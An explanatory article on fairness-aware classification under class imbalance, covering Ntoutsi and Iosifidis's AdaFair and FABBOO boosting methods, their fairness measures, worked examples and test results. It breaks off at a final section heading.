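# Fairness under class imbalance: Eirini Ntoutsi, Vasileios Iosifidis and the methods AdaFair and FABBOO

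## How can a classifier pass a fairness test while failing the minority class?

Fairness-aware machine learning studies predictive models that do not disadvantage people because of their gender, race or a similar attribute. Much of it concerns classification, which means sorting cases into classes such as "high income" and "low income". A typical method aims for few errors overall and similar results for different groups of people. The computer scientists Eirini Ntoutsi and Vasileios Iosifidis argue that these aims are not enough under class imbalance, when one class (the majority) has many more members than the other (the minority). A classifier can then make few errors, treat the groups alike and still miss almost everyone in the minority class. "Minority" here means a rare outcome, not an ethnic or social minority.

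Iosifidis and Ntoutsi (2019) set out the argument in *AdaFair*, along with a learning method of the same name. Iosifidis, Roy and Ntoutsi (2022) extended both in *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting*. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi then worked at the L3S Research Center and Leibniz University Hannover. Ntoutsi is now a full professor for Open Source Intelligence at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich and still a member of L3S, according to Ntoutsi's own page, *Prof. Dr. Eirini Ntoutsi*.

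### Measures of error and measures of fairness

Suppose a classifier gives each person one of two labels, positive or negative. The positive class is the outcome it has to detect, and in the datasets of this field it is usually the rarer one. Four counts describe the result: true positives (TP) and true negatives (TN), which the classifier gets right, and false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), which it gets wrong. Performance measures follow from these counts:

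- The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of actual positives that the classifier finds: TPR = TP / (TP + FN).
- The true negative rate is the share of actual negatives that it leaves alone: TNR = TN / (TN + FP).
- The error rate is the share of all people with a wrong label, (FN + FP) / (TP + TN + FN + FP). Accuracy is one minus this rate.
- The balanced error rate is 1 − ½ (TPR + TNR), which is the average of the error rates in the two classes.

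Researchers measure fairness by comparing a protected group, such as women, with a non-protected group. Iosifidis and colleagues use three measures, and a score of zero counts as fair on each. Statistical parity is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct. Equal opportunity is the difference between the groups' TPRs. Equalized odds, which the 2022 paper calls disparate mistreatment, is the sum of the absolute differences in false positive rates (1 − TNR) and false negative rates (1 − TPR), so it ranges from 0 to 2.

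### A worked example

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, 500 belong to the protected group. Sixty people are actual positives, 20 in the protected group and 40 outside it. One classifier, "reject-all", labels everyone negative. Another, "screening", labels 80% of the positives and 15% of the negatives in each group as positive.

| | Reject-all | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Positives found, protected group | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
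| Positives found, non-protected group | 0 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Negatives wrongly accepted | 0 of 940 | 141 of 940 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 84.7% |
| Balanced error rate | 0.5 | 0.175 |
| Equal opportunity | 0 | 0 |
| Equalized odds | 0 | 0 |
| Statistical parity | 0 | 2.6 points |

Anyone choosing between the two classifiers by accuracy and equalized odds would pick reject-all, even though it identifies no positives. Balanced error reverses the ranking because it gives both classes equal weight, so reject-all's TPR of zero adds 0.5 to its balanced error however few positives there are.

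In the last row, statistical parity, reject-all is fairer than screening, which has a gap of 2.6 points. Screening accepts 88 protected people (17.6%) and 101 others (20.2%). When both groups have the same TPR and the same false positive rate (FPR), a group's acceptance rate is FPR + b × (TPR − FPR), where b is the share of positives in the group. Here b is 4% in the protected group and 8% in the other, and TPR − FPR is 0.65, so the acceptance rates differ by 4 × 0.65 = 2.6 points. When the shares of positives differ, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds exactly can reach exact statistical parity only if its TPR equals its FPR, meaning that its labels carry no information about who is positive. Reject-all meets this condition because both of its rates are 0.

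### Why the masking is general

The same problem arises in less extreme cases. If both groups' TPRs lie between zero and t, they differ by at most t, so the equal opportunity gap cannot exceed t. If both false positive rates also lie below f, equalized odds cannot exceed t + f. A classifier that finds fewer than 5% of the positives in each group and wrongly accepts fewer than 1% of the negatives will therefore score below 0.06 on a scale that goes up to 2, even if nothing was done to make it fair.

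The gap is also below 5 points if both TPRs are above 95%. A small gap is therefore compatible with both a very good classifier and a nearly useless one, and they can be distinguished only by looking at the TPRs themselves.

A small difference in TPR can also be a large relative gap. TPRs of 2% and 10% are 8 points apart, but positives in one group are five times as likely to be correctly classified as positives in the other. A ratio would show this, but for reject-all the ratio is zero divided by zero. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, prefer differences partly because they run into division by zero less often. They also analyse accuracy equality, which compares the groups' accuracies. In the worked example, reject-all is 96% accurate for the protected group and 92% accurate for the other, so by this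 measure the protected group would misleadingly appear better served.

Minimizing the ordinary error rate can push a method towards low TPRs. Moving from reject-all to screening corrects 48 errors but creates 141 new ones, so a method that minimizes this rate will favour reject-all. If it must also close a gap between groups, lowering the higher TPR often adds fewer errors than raising the lower one. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi reported a real case from 2019. On KDD census, a US income dataset with 6% positives, a fairness method by Krasanakis and colleagues reached an equalized odds score of only 2% and labelled nearly all negatives correctly, but its TPRs were below 20% in both groups.

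### Is equal failure unfair, or only inaccurate?

The 2022 paper gives two answers, not quite consistent, to whether reject-all is unfair or just a bad classifier. Its abstract treats the failure as discrimination, because methods that protect overall accuracy may deny an already underrepresented group basic entitlements such as "equal credit opportunity". Its section on definitions, however, concedes that such a classifier "might still be fair" and attributes the failure to predictive performance, a separate goal. The worked example supports the second answer, at least when fairness means comparing groups, because reject-all turns away all 20 protected positives and all 40 other positives, a rate of 100% for both groups.

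The missing premise would be that fairness concerns how well people fare as well as how equally. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) supply this premise in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They object to "levelling down", a term from political philosophy for achieving equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. If a model finds 6 of the 20 protected positives and 20 of the 40 others, the gap is 20 points. Replacing the model with reject-all closes the gap, but 26 people lose a correct positive label and nobody gains one. Strict egalitarians can still call this an improvement in one respect, because they value equality for its own sake. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down may sometimes be justified, but find that researchers in the field rarely measure or report what is needed to justify it. They propose minimum rate constraints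 instead, which require every group to reach an acceptable level of, for instance, recall.

Levelling down also happens outside toy examples. After a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta introduced a system to make the audience of housing advertisements resemble the eligible population. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, one of each pair with the system and one without. With the system, the racial imbalance fell below the settlement's 10% threshold in all 18 pairs that tested it, so a compliance report that listed only the imbalance would have shown a success. But the advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average. The researchers examined results by group for a hair-product advertisement, and both groups saw it less in four of six pairs. The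 copies ran on separate audiences, so other advertisers' bids may explain part of the difference, and ad delivery is not strictly classification.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits on four prediction tasks from US census surveys. One fairness method, which sets a separate cut-off for each group so that their error rates match, lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both in the whole population and in the worst-off combination of race and sex. Balanced accuracy (one minus the balanced error rate) fell by 5.7 and 3.2 points respectively. According to Tomar, these losses occur because groups can share a pair of error rates only if every group can attain it, so the group that is hardest to predict sets the limit for the rest.

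However, only 1.7% of the cases in which this method had narrowed a race or sex gap stayed within one point of the original model's accuracy. An auditor with a simple rule against large losses of accuracy would have rejected nearly all the others. That rule fails on the worked example, where reject-all is 9.3 points more accurate than screening. Ntoutsi and Iosifidis thus add to the general complaint about levelling down that, under class imbalance, an accuracy requirement may miss it and may even reward it.

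Minimum rates are not a complete answer either. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that "levelling up" is a family of criteria, since someone must still choose which quantity has to exceed the threshold, such as the selection rate or the TPR. A minimum also permits some levelling down in groups above it. The software toolkit *OxonFair* (2024) lets a user require, for example, a recall of at least 0.7 in every group, but its documentation warns that this can reduce recall in a group that was already above the minimum if doing so improves accuracy. The toolkit has a separate option to prevent this.

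Institutions can also select only a limited number of people. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) raises the question of why, if missing people is the harm, a classifier shouldn't select everyone. Accepting everyone gives a TPR of 100% in both groups and equalized odds of 0, and would meet any minimum requirement for recall. Balanced error does rule it out, since it gives accept-all the same 0.5 as reject-all, but it doesn't account for how many people an institution has room to accept. Screening accepts 189 people. If a programme had 100 places and filled them at random from those 189, its expected TPR would be about 42% in each group, and the shortfall would be due to the limit on places rather than to any fairness method.

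### When a positive label is bad news

So far a positive label has been something to want. It need not be. The four datasets on which Iosifidis and Ntoutsi tested AdaFair differ in this respect:

| Dataset | Positive class | Protected group | Negatives per positive | Accuracy of reject-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | income above $50,000 | women | 3.03 | 76% |
| Bank | subscribes to a term deposit | married people | 7.57 | 89% |
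| Compass | re-arrest within two years | women | 1.12 | 54% |
| KDD census | income above $50,000 | women | 15.11 | 94% |

In Compass, which holds records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, a false negative spares someone the label of likely reoffender, and any harm from reoffending falls on other people. A false positive puts that label on someone who would not have reoffended. If the worked example is read this way, screening wrongly labels 141 people, while reject-all labels nobody, so "rejecting the minority class" works in favor of the people being assessed. The same is true of a model that predicts loan default. Equal opportunity also changes its meaning, because the group with the lower TPR is now treated more leniently, and the gap in false positive rates measures the difference in undeserved harm.

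Both AdaFair papers use the same formulas for all four datasets. This matters less for Compass, because its classes are almost the same size and there is little masking to correct. The Bank data are a weaker example of denying someone a benefit than the abstract's mention of credit suggests, because a missed positive there is a customer whom the bank fails to identify as a likely buyer. The two income datasets fit the argument best, if someone uses predicted income to grant a benefit.

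### What the balanced error rate assumes

Iosifidis and Ntoutsi replace the error rate with the balanced error rate, and AdaFair uses it to choose its final model. This repairs the ranking in the worked example, but it brings in a judgement of its own about how bad each kind of mistake is. The judgement becomes visible in the formula for expected cost, which *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) describes as the average cost of a system's decisions when the user sets a price for each kind of error. With a share π of positives, a price a for a missed positive and a price b for a wrongly accepted negative, it is

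expected cost = a × π × (1 − TPR) + b × (1 − π) × (1 − TNR).

The error rate sets a = b = 1. The balanced error rate sets a = 1/(2π) and b = 1/(2(1 − π)), so a missed positive counts (1 − π)/π times as much as a wrongly accepted negative. This ratio is the number of negatives per positive, which is 15.7 in the worked example, 15.1 in KDD census and about 3 in Adult census. The two census datasets have the same prediction task, yet relative to a wrongly accepted negative, a missed high earner counts about five times as much in KDD census as in Adult census, only because high earners are rarer in KDD census.

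Screening is better than rejecting everyone if 48 missed positives are worse than 141 wrongly accepted negatives, that is, if one wrongful refusal is more than roughly 2.9 times as bad as one wrongful acceptance. Someone who thinks it is ten times as bad will prefer screening, which also has the better balanced error. A lender that loses the whole principal on a bad loan but only some interest on a refused good one has a ratio below 1 and would lose less money by refusing everybody, though applicants would weigh the two errors differently.

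*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for medical image analysis, accordingly recommends balanced accuracy when each class should contribute equally, and notes that expected cost can account for the class frequencies of the population where the system will run. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) treats the weight given to each kind of error and the balance of the classes as separate choices. Balanced error fixes both, which makes it a sensible default when the harm from each kind of error is unknown, but a poor choice when a hospital or lender can say how large that harm is and who bears it.

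## How does AdaFair work, and what did its tests show?

AdaFair modifies AdaBoost, a learning method that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1997. AdaBoost combines many weak learners, models so simple that each may be only slightly better than guessing. The AdaFair tests used decision stumps, each of which assigns a label based on one fact about a person, such as whether they work more than 40 hours a week.

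### Ordinary AdaBoost

AdaBoost gives every training case the same weight at the start and then repeats three steps:

1. Train a stump on the weighted cases and compute its weighted error, err, which is the share of the total weight that lies on cases it misclassifies.
2. Give the stump a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − err) / err). A stump with an error near 0.5 gets almost no vote.
3. Multiply the weight of each misclassified case by e^α and the weight of each correctly classified case by e^−α, then rescale all weights so that they sum to 1.

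If err is 0.2, α is ½ ln 4, or about 0.69, so the weights of misclassified cases double and the other weights halve. Both sets then have the same total weight (0.2 × 2 = 0.8 × ½), so the next stump can't do well if it makes the same mistakes. The final classifier adds up the votes of all the stumps. None of these steps depends on which group a person belongs to.

### One round of AdaFair

Iosifidis and Ntoutsi changed the third step. After each new stump, AdaFair takes the combined vote of all stumps so far and compares the two groups' error rates, separately for actual positives and actual negatives. They call this measure cumulative fairness, because it describes the whole ensemble and not just the latest stump. Within each class, the group with the higher error rate counts as disadvantaged. Members of that group whom the latest stump misclassified get an extra factor of 1 + u, where u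 is the size of the gap. In the 2019 version, a misclassified case therefore changes as follows before rescaling:

new weight = old weight × e^(α × confidence) × (1 + u).

The value of u is 0 for other misclassified cases, and correctly classified cases keep their weight. Confidence measures how certain the stump's label is, so a misclassified case gains more weight when the confidence in its wrong label is higher.

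Suppose err is 0.2, confidence is 1, and the ensemble so far finds 40% of the protected positives and 70% of the others. A misclassified case normally doubles in weight, but the 30-point gap multiplies the weight of a missed protected positive by a further 1.3, for a total of 2.6. If there is no gap among the negatives and the missed protected positives held 5% of the total weight, their share rises to 10.6%, compared with 8.3% without the fairness factor. The effect of one round is small, but AdaFair runs for up to 200 rounds and remeasures the gap each time. The factor shrinks as the gap closes and applies to the other group if the ensemble overshoots.

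A classifier that labels few women positive also makes few false positives among women, so among actual negatives the disadvantaged group is often the non-protected one, men. AdaFair then adds weight to women wrongly labelled negative and to men wrongly labelled positive, and both changes push later decision stumps towards equal error rates for the two groups.

The formulas printed in the two papers contradict this description. They define the gap as the non-protected group's false negative rate minus the protected group's, which is 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30 in the example, yet they give protected positives the extra weight when the gap is *above* zero. This rule would favour the group that is already ahead. The papers' written explanations clearly give the boost to the disadvantaged group, and the formulas would too if they used TPRs instead of false negative rates. The small gaps in the tests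 would also be hard to explain if the software followed the printed signs.

### How many stumps to keep

After training, AdaFair keeps only the first θ stumps and discards the rest. It chooses the θ that minimizes

c × (balanced error rate) + (1 − c) × (error rate) + (unfairness),

where unfairness in the 2019 version is equalized odds and c is a number between 0 and 1 that the user sets. The two hypothetical classifiers from the previous section, reject-all and screening, show what c does. With c = 0, reject-all scores 0.06 and screening 0.153, so reject-all wins. With c = 1 the scores are 0.5 and 0.175, and screening wins. The switch comes at a c of about 0.22. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi recommend c = 1.

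Even with c = 1, this formula can favour levelling down. For example, suppose one ensemble finds 70% of positives in the protected group and 80% in the other, while a shorter one finds 60% in each, with the same TNR throughout and equally many positives in both groups. The shorter ensemble's balanced error is 0.075 higher, but its equalized odds is 0.10 lower, so AdaFair would choose it even though it finds fewer positives in both groups. Including balanced error in the formula only limits how far TPRs can fall to narrow the gap.

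AdaFair deals with class imbalance directly only at this selection stage. In the 2022 extension, Iosifidis and colleagues report that they also tried adding class costs during training, but these interacted with the fairness costs and made the model unstable. Class costs can work without fairness costs. *AdaCC* (Iosifidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2022) describes a boosting method that resets the class costs in every round based on the ensemble's errors so far. On 27 imbalanced datasets, its balanced accuracy was 3.4% to 21.4% better than that of 12 other cost-sensitive boosting methods. The method has no fairness component, so the problem of combining class costs with fairness costs remained unsolved.

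### The 2019 tests

Iosifidis and Ntoutsi tested AdaFair on Adult census, Bank, Compass and KDD census. They split each dataset at random into equal training and test halves, ran up to 200 rounds with c = 1, and averaged the results over ten such splits. Four other methods served as comparisons:

- AdaBoost, which ignores both fairness and imbalance.
- SMOTEBoost, a version of AdaBoost that creates artificial minority cases in every round by interpolating between real ones. It addresses imbalance but not fairness.
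- The method of Krasanakis and colleagues, which assumes that the recorded labels hide a fairer set of labels and repeatedly reweights the training cases towards them.
- The method of Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, who coined the term "disparate mistreatment". They train a logistic regression under a constraint that limits the covariance between group membership and how far misclassified people lie on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

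The two fairness methods both minimize a loss over all cases, without extra weight for the minority class. The results differed most on KDD census, where positives are rarest:

| Method | Equalized odds | Balanced accuracy compared with AdaFair |
|---|---|---|
| AdaFair | 2% | – |
| Krasanakis et al. | 2% | 25 points lower |
| AdaBoost | 28% | 18 points lower |
| SMOTEBoost | 36% | 8 points lower |

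AdaFair and the method of Krasanakis and colleagues look identical by equalized odds, but AdaFair's TPRs were above 80% in both groups, compared with the TPRs below 20% mentioned earlier. The method of Zafar and colleagues could not find workable parameters on this dataset. SMOTEBoost had better balanced accuracy than AdaBoost but a wider gap between the groups, so treating the imbalance alone did not produce fairness. However, SMOTEBoost may have been at a disadvantage because its setting of 500 artificial cases per round, taken literally, is small compared with the roughly 9,300 real positives in the training half.

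Iosifidis and Ntoutsi describe AdaFair's TNRs as only slightly worse than those of the other fairness methods, but on KDD census the gap must have been larger than that suggests. AdaFair's balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, was 25 points higher there, so the two rates together were 50 points higher. Its TPR alone was over 60 points higher, which implies a TNR at least 10 points lower. Per 1,000 people, AdaFair found at least 37 more of the 62 positives and misclassified roughly 94 or more additional negatives.

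On Bank, AdaFair wrongly accepted fewer negatives for each additional positive it found. Its TPR was 33 points higher than that of Zafar and colleagues' method in each group, and its TNR was 6 to 7 points lower. Per 1,000 customers, it found about 39 more positives and wrongly accepted about 57 more negatives. On Adult census, AdaFair's TPR was higher than that of Krasanakis and colleagues' method by 29 points in the protected group and 22 points in the other group, but its equalized odds was 3 points worse. SMOTEBoost had the best balanced accuracy on Adult census, 2 points above AdaFair's.

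If AdaFair's advantage comes from handling imbalance, it should disappear on the Compass dataset, whose classes are nearly equal in size, and it largely did. The method of Krasanakis and colleagues was slightly ahead on equalized odds (by 0.6 points) and balanced accuracy (by 0.2 points), though its results varied more from split to split.

Iosifidis and Ntoutsi report a p-value below 0.001 from a paired t-test for every comparison with another method. The ten splits draw on the same people, so their results are not independent and the test overstates the certainty. This hardly matters for a 60-point difference in TPR, but it does for differences of less than one point on Compass.

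### What changed in 2022

The 2022 version can target statistical parity or equal opportunity instead of equalized odds. It also chooses θ on a validation set, a third of the training half that is not used to fit the stumps, whereas the 2019 version chose θ on the training data. It no longer uses confidence scores, and it again lowers the weights of correctly classified cases, as ordinary AdaBoost does. In the example above, a misclassified protected positive would now end the round with about five times the weight of a correctly classified case that started with the same weight, instead of 2.6 times. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi have released the extended version as a Python package.

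On KDD census, AdaFair's TPRs fell from above 80% to above 65%, while equalized odds stayed at 2%. Dropping the confidence scores probably explains much of the fall. When Iosifidis and Ntoutsi removed the scores in 2019, the model misclassified many more positives on this dataset (they put the difference at 23%) and fewer negatives. AdaFair's lead in balanced accuracy over the method of Krasanakis and colleagues shrank only from 25 to 22 points, so it must have regained in TNR most of what it lost in TPR. On Compass, AdaFair's deficit in equalized odds grew from 0.6 to 3.5 points.

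The tests for statistical parity compared AdaFair with a method that trains an ordinary AdaBoost and then shifts its decision boundary for one group. AdaFair had the smaller gap on all four datasets, and its balanced accuracy was 10 points higher on Bank and KDD census, 5 points higher on Adult census and 1 point higher on Compass. SMOTEBoost had higher balanced accuracy than AdaFair on the three imbalanced datasets, by 2 to 5 points, but with much larger gaps. AdaFair's weighting is less suited to this measure. It gives extra weight to every misclassified member of the group with fewer positive labels, including people whom the stump wrongly labelled positive, and correcting those mistakes widens the gap.

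A longer run of 500 rounds showed that the results depend on when training stops. On the three imbalanced datasets, error and fairness fluctuated for about the first 100 rounds and then settled. The balanced error on Bank kept falling until about round 400, so AdaFair may perform better there than it did in the main tests, which stopped at 200. On Compass, the balanced error rose gradually as training went on.

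### Which parts of AdaFair do the work?

Both papers include a version of AdaFair that measures the gap of the latest stump alone. Its gaps were larger on every dataset. The table gives the increase over normal AdaFair in percentage points:

| Dataset | Equalized odds, 2019 | Equalized odds, 2022 | Statistical parity, 2022 | Equal opportunity, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | 52 | 78 | 31 | 15 |
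| Bank | 15 | 59 | 12 | 2 |
| Compass | 15 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| KDD census | 45 | 80 | 15 | 8 |

A stump uses a single feature, so its own gap can be large even when the ensemble's is small. Suppose 20 stumps together treat women and men alike, and the next one misses far more women than men. The version without cumulative fairness would add weight to the missed women, although the combined vote may still be fair, and the following stump could then favor women. The recorded costs fit this explanation: they fluctuated throughout without cumulative fairness, but settled between −0.05 and 0.05 in normal AdaFair. Cumulative fairness is the best-supported part of the design, although its benefit was small for equal opportunity on Bank.

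The other test compared c = 1 with c = 0, which selects by ordinary error instead of balanced error. Gaps stayed small at both settings, but on the imbalanced datasets the TPRs were much lower with c = 0, so AdaFair itself showed the masking problem at that setting.

| Dataset | TPR gain from c = 0 to c = 1, 2019 | TNR loss, 2019 | TPR gain, 2022 | TNR loss, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | 15–18 points | 5 | 11–12 points | 4–5 |
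| Bank | 56 points | 8–9 | 16 points | 1–2 |
| KDD census | 20 points | 5–6 | 27 points | 4 |

The setting of c doesn't affect training, only how many stumps are kept afterwards, so the 56-point difference on Bank comes from keeping more or fewer stumps from the same sequence. The 2019 selection with c = 0 may have chosen an early ensemble that labelled almost everyone negative. Three years later, the gain on Bank was less than a third as large, while the gain on KDD census had grown. The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size depends heavily on implementation details.

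The fairness costs also seem to help the minority class. In the 500-round run, balanced error on the imbalanced datasets fell as training progressed, even though no training step addresses imbalance. Iosifidis and colleagues attribute this to the extra weight on missed positives.

### An earlier method that did as well

For equal opportunity, the 2022 paper compares AdaFair with FAE (Iosifidis, Fetahu and Ntoutsi, 2020), which rebalances the data before training. FAE builds many small training sets, each containing all the protected positives and the same number each of protected negatives, non-protected positives and non-protected negatives. It trains an AdaBoost model on each set, combines the models, and then lowers the decision threshold for whichever group has the lower TPR. If the ensemble finds 40 of 100 protected positives and 70% of non-protected positives, the protected group's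 threshold is lowered until the ensemble finds 30 more. Using FAE therefore requires knowing each person's group when deciding.

Their own tests, which used logistic regressions instead of stumps, show the effect of each step. On Adult census, ordinary AdaBoost had a balanced accuracy of 76.6% and a TPR gap of 11.9 points. EasyEnsemble, which balances only the classes, raised balanced accuracy to 80.6% but widened the gap to 15.7 points, as SMOTEBoost did on KDD census. Balancing groups and classes together gave a balanced accuracy of 80.9% and a gap of 4.3 points in favour of women. With the threshold shift, FAE reached 81.1% and a gap of 1.5 points.

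In the 2022 comparison, FAE and AdaFair had similar equal opportunity scores and similar balanced accuracy on all four datasets. On Bank, however, FAE's TPR was 17 points higher in both groups, while its TNR was 17 points lower for the protected group and 10 points lower for the other. The comparison supports the claim that fairness and imbalance need joint treatment, since both methods provide it, but it gives no reason to think this has to happen inside the boosting rounds, at least for equal opportunity. The paper does not compare the two methods on equalized odds, where AdaFair's results were most distinctive.

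### What the error bound covers

AdaBoost comes with a guarantee about its errors on the training data. Each round multiplies an upper bound on the training error by 2√(err × (1 − err)), which is 0.8 when err is 0.2. Twenty such rounds bring the bound down to about 1%. AdaFair changes the weights, so Iosifidis and colleagues derived a new bound in 2022:

training error ≤ (1/γ) × Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T.

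Here Z is the sum of all weights in a round before rescaling, and γ is a constant smaller than the product of any one training case's accumulated fairness factors. To keep each Z small, AdaFair computes a stump's vote as α = ½ ln(R/W), where R is the weight of the correctly classified cases and W the weight of the misclassified ones, both including the fairness factors. R must exceed W.

The bound can loosen even when that condition holds. With this vote, Z equals 2√(R × W). If a stump has a weighted error of 0.4, and half of that error is on cases with a fairness factor of 1.3, then R is 0.6, W is 0.2 + 0.26 = 0.46, and Z is about 1.05. The round therefore loosens the bound by about 5%, even though R exceeds W. The factor 1/γ can offset this only if every training case has gained some extra weight during training.

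The bound also applies only to ordinary training error, not to balanced error or unfairness. On KDD census, a classifier that rejects everyone would satisfy even a bound of 6%. Only the tests provide evidence that AdaFair is fair and finds the minority class.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, explain why such guarantees are hard to keep. AdaBoost's proof relies on weights determined exactly by the ensemble's past errors, and fairness factors change those weights. They therefore train each weak learner on fairness-adjusted weights but compute its vote from the weights AdaBoost would have used. The bound then depends on the learner's edge (0.5 minus its weighted error) minus a "fairness cost" that grows with the distance between the two sets of weights. This recovers an AdaBoost-style guarantee as long as the edge exceeds the fairness cost, but it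 too covers only training error. Asiaee and Aryan also state that fair training weights do not guarantee a fair classifier.

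## How does FABBOO keep decisions fair on a data stream, and what did its tests show?

AdaFair needs all its training data at the start because it goes through the same cases up to 200 times. But a lender or an employment agency receives cases one at a time over years, in what computer scientists call a data stream. During that time, the relation between the features of a case and its outcome can change, which is called concept drift. In a recession, for example, a job and an income that used to predict repayment may no longer do so. Concept drift can make a fair model unfair, and so can the updates that keep the model accurate.

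Iosifidis and Ntoutsi presented a boosting method for data streams in *FABBOO* (2020) and extended it with Zhang in *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams* (2021). FABBOO weights cases to counter class imbalance and separately moves a decision threshold to counter unfairness.

### Predict, see the true label, update

FABBOO predicts a label for each new case, then receives the true label and updates its model before the next case arrives. Each case tests the model before training it, so no separate test set is needed.

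This procedure assumes that every true label arrives quickly. In lending and hiring that is usually false, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Measuring fairness only on the people it accepted doesn't help, because Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the equal opportunity gap among accepted people is always zero. Every positive in that set was accepted, so the TPR is 100% in both groups. Statistical parity is easier to measure, since it needs no true labels.

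Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, warn that a classifier can satisfy a fairness constraint on the data it has gathered but badly violate it in the population. Their algorithm first accepts everyone for a while to collect labels. FABBOO has no such phase, and its tests used datasets in which all the labels were already known.

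### Weights for the rarer class

FABBOO builds on OSBoost, which Chen, Lin and Lu (2012) introduced in *An Online Boosting Algorithm with Theoretical Justifications*. OSBoost keeps a fixed number of weak learners and passes each new case through them in order. It can't finish training one learner before starting the next, as AdaBoost does, because later cases in the stream haven't arrived yet. Each case starts with a weight of 1, which shrinks as learners classify the case correctly and returns towards 1 as they get it wrong. With the settings of the 2020 tests, a case that the first ten learners classify correctly with full confidence reaches the eleventh with a weight of about 0.6. OSBoost never lets a weight exceed 1, because a learner that trains on each case only once learns little if a few cases have most of the weight.

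FABBOO adapts to concept drift by using Adaptive Hoeffding Trees as its weak learners. These decision trees grow as cases arrive and replace branches whose performance declines.

To this, FABBOO adds a factor for class imbalance. It keeps a running share of positives, W+, and of negatives, W−. After each case it computes

new W+ = λ × old W+ + (1 − λ) × (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative),

where λ, the decay factor, sets how much the past counts. The imbalance monitor is W+ − W−, and FABBOO divides a positive's weight by 1 + W+ − W−. The two shares sum to 1, so this divisor equals 2W+. If W+ is 0.15, the weight of a positive rises by a factor of 1/0.30, or 3.33. The balanced error rate puts the same price, 1/(2π), on a missed positive. FABBOO thus builds into training the correction for imbalance that AdaFair applies only when it selects its final ensemble.

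The 2020 version raises the weights of the minority class and leaves the majority's weights unchanged. The 2021 version also divides a negative's weight by 2W−, which is 1.7 in the example. A positive then counts 5.7 times as much as a negative, instead of 3.3 times, which matches the ratio of negatives to positives (0.85 to 0.15). Neither version fixes in advance which class is the minority, so this can change during the stream.

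The tests set λ to 0.9, which limits the correction more than the papers mention. FABBOO updates W+ before it weights a case, so W+ is at least 0.1 when a positive is weighted. Calculating from the formula, the factor cannot exceed 5, and it averages between 3 and 4 on KDD census, where 6.2% of cases are positive. Full inverse-frequency weighting would need a factor of 8 there. At this setting, a label also loses half its influence on the monitor after seven further cases, although the two papers describe the monitor as covering the whole history of the stream.

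FABBOO applies the class factor after OSBoost's cap of 1, so a weight can rise above 1. The error guarantee that Chen and colleagues proved assumes weights between 0 and 1, so it doesn't directly apply to FABBOO.

### A moving threshold for the protected group

FABBOO counts its decisions since the stream began. Suppose it has accepted 300 of 1,000 non-protected people and 200 of 1,000 protected people. Statistical parity would have required 1,000 × 0.3 = 300 acceptances in the protected group, so 100 are missing. FABBOO keeps a sliding window of recent protected people whose true label was positive. It sorts those it wrongly rejected by score, highest first, and the 100th score becomes the new threshold for the protected group. The threshold for everyone else stays at 0.5. Early in the stream, when the window holds too few people, FABBOO uses the highest score among those wrongly rejected.

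The calculation for equal opportunity is the same, except that it counts only actual positives. The 2021 version adds predictive equality, the difference between the groups' TNRs. Iosifidis and colleagues left out the test results for predictive equality because they resembled those for equal opportunity.

FABBOO needs true labels to set its threshold. It ranks the people in a window whom it rejected and who turned out to be positive, but a lender could not identify them, because it would not learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The statistical parity version has the same problem, even though measuring the gap itself needs no labels. The imbalance monitor would also be inaccurate, because it would receive only the labels of accepted people, among whom positives are usually more common.

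### What fairness since the start of the stream implies

FABBOO measures "cumulative" fairness over all decisions made so far, whereas AdaFair measures it over all weak learners built so far. FABBOO must therefore offset an early gap against one group with a later gap in that group's favour. If another 1,000 people arrive from each group and FABBOO again accepts 300 of the non-protected, it must accept 400 of the protected to bring both totals to 600 of 2,000. Among these later applicants, the acceptance rate is 10 percentage points higher for the protected group.

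Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems*, give an example of the same arithmetic. Over four semesters, one lecturer taught 8.5 courses and another taught 3.5, and three more courses now need a teacher. An equal split is perfectly fair for the semester but scores 0.67 out of 1 on a measure that includes the past. Giving all three to the second lecturer scores 0 for the semester and 0.87 on the measure that includes the past.

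When FABBOO corrects for past unfairness on a stream of loan applicants, the people who benefit are generally not the ones the lender wrongly refused. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi justify the cumulative measure by noting that small disadvantages can add up, as in research on pay gaps that widened in the years after hiring. This argument is strongest when the same people face repeated decisions, and weaker when each person appears in the stream only once, unless group totals matter in their own right.

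Recent unfairness can also go unnoticed when it is averaged over a long history. After 100,000 people from each group, a tolerance of 2 points allows 2,000 missing acceptances, all of which could fall in the latest month. The FABBOO tests avoided this with a tolerance of 0.01 points. Torres and colleagues propose discounting older decisions, while Bechavod and colleagues require fairness in every round and allow no offsetting between rounds.

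FABBOO adjusts only the protected group's threshold, so it cannot actively correct a cumulative gap that disadvantages the other group. Iosifidis and colleagues left that problem to future work.

### Masking in the earlier stream methods

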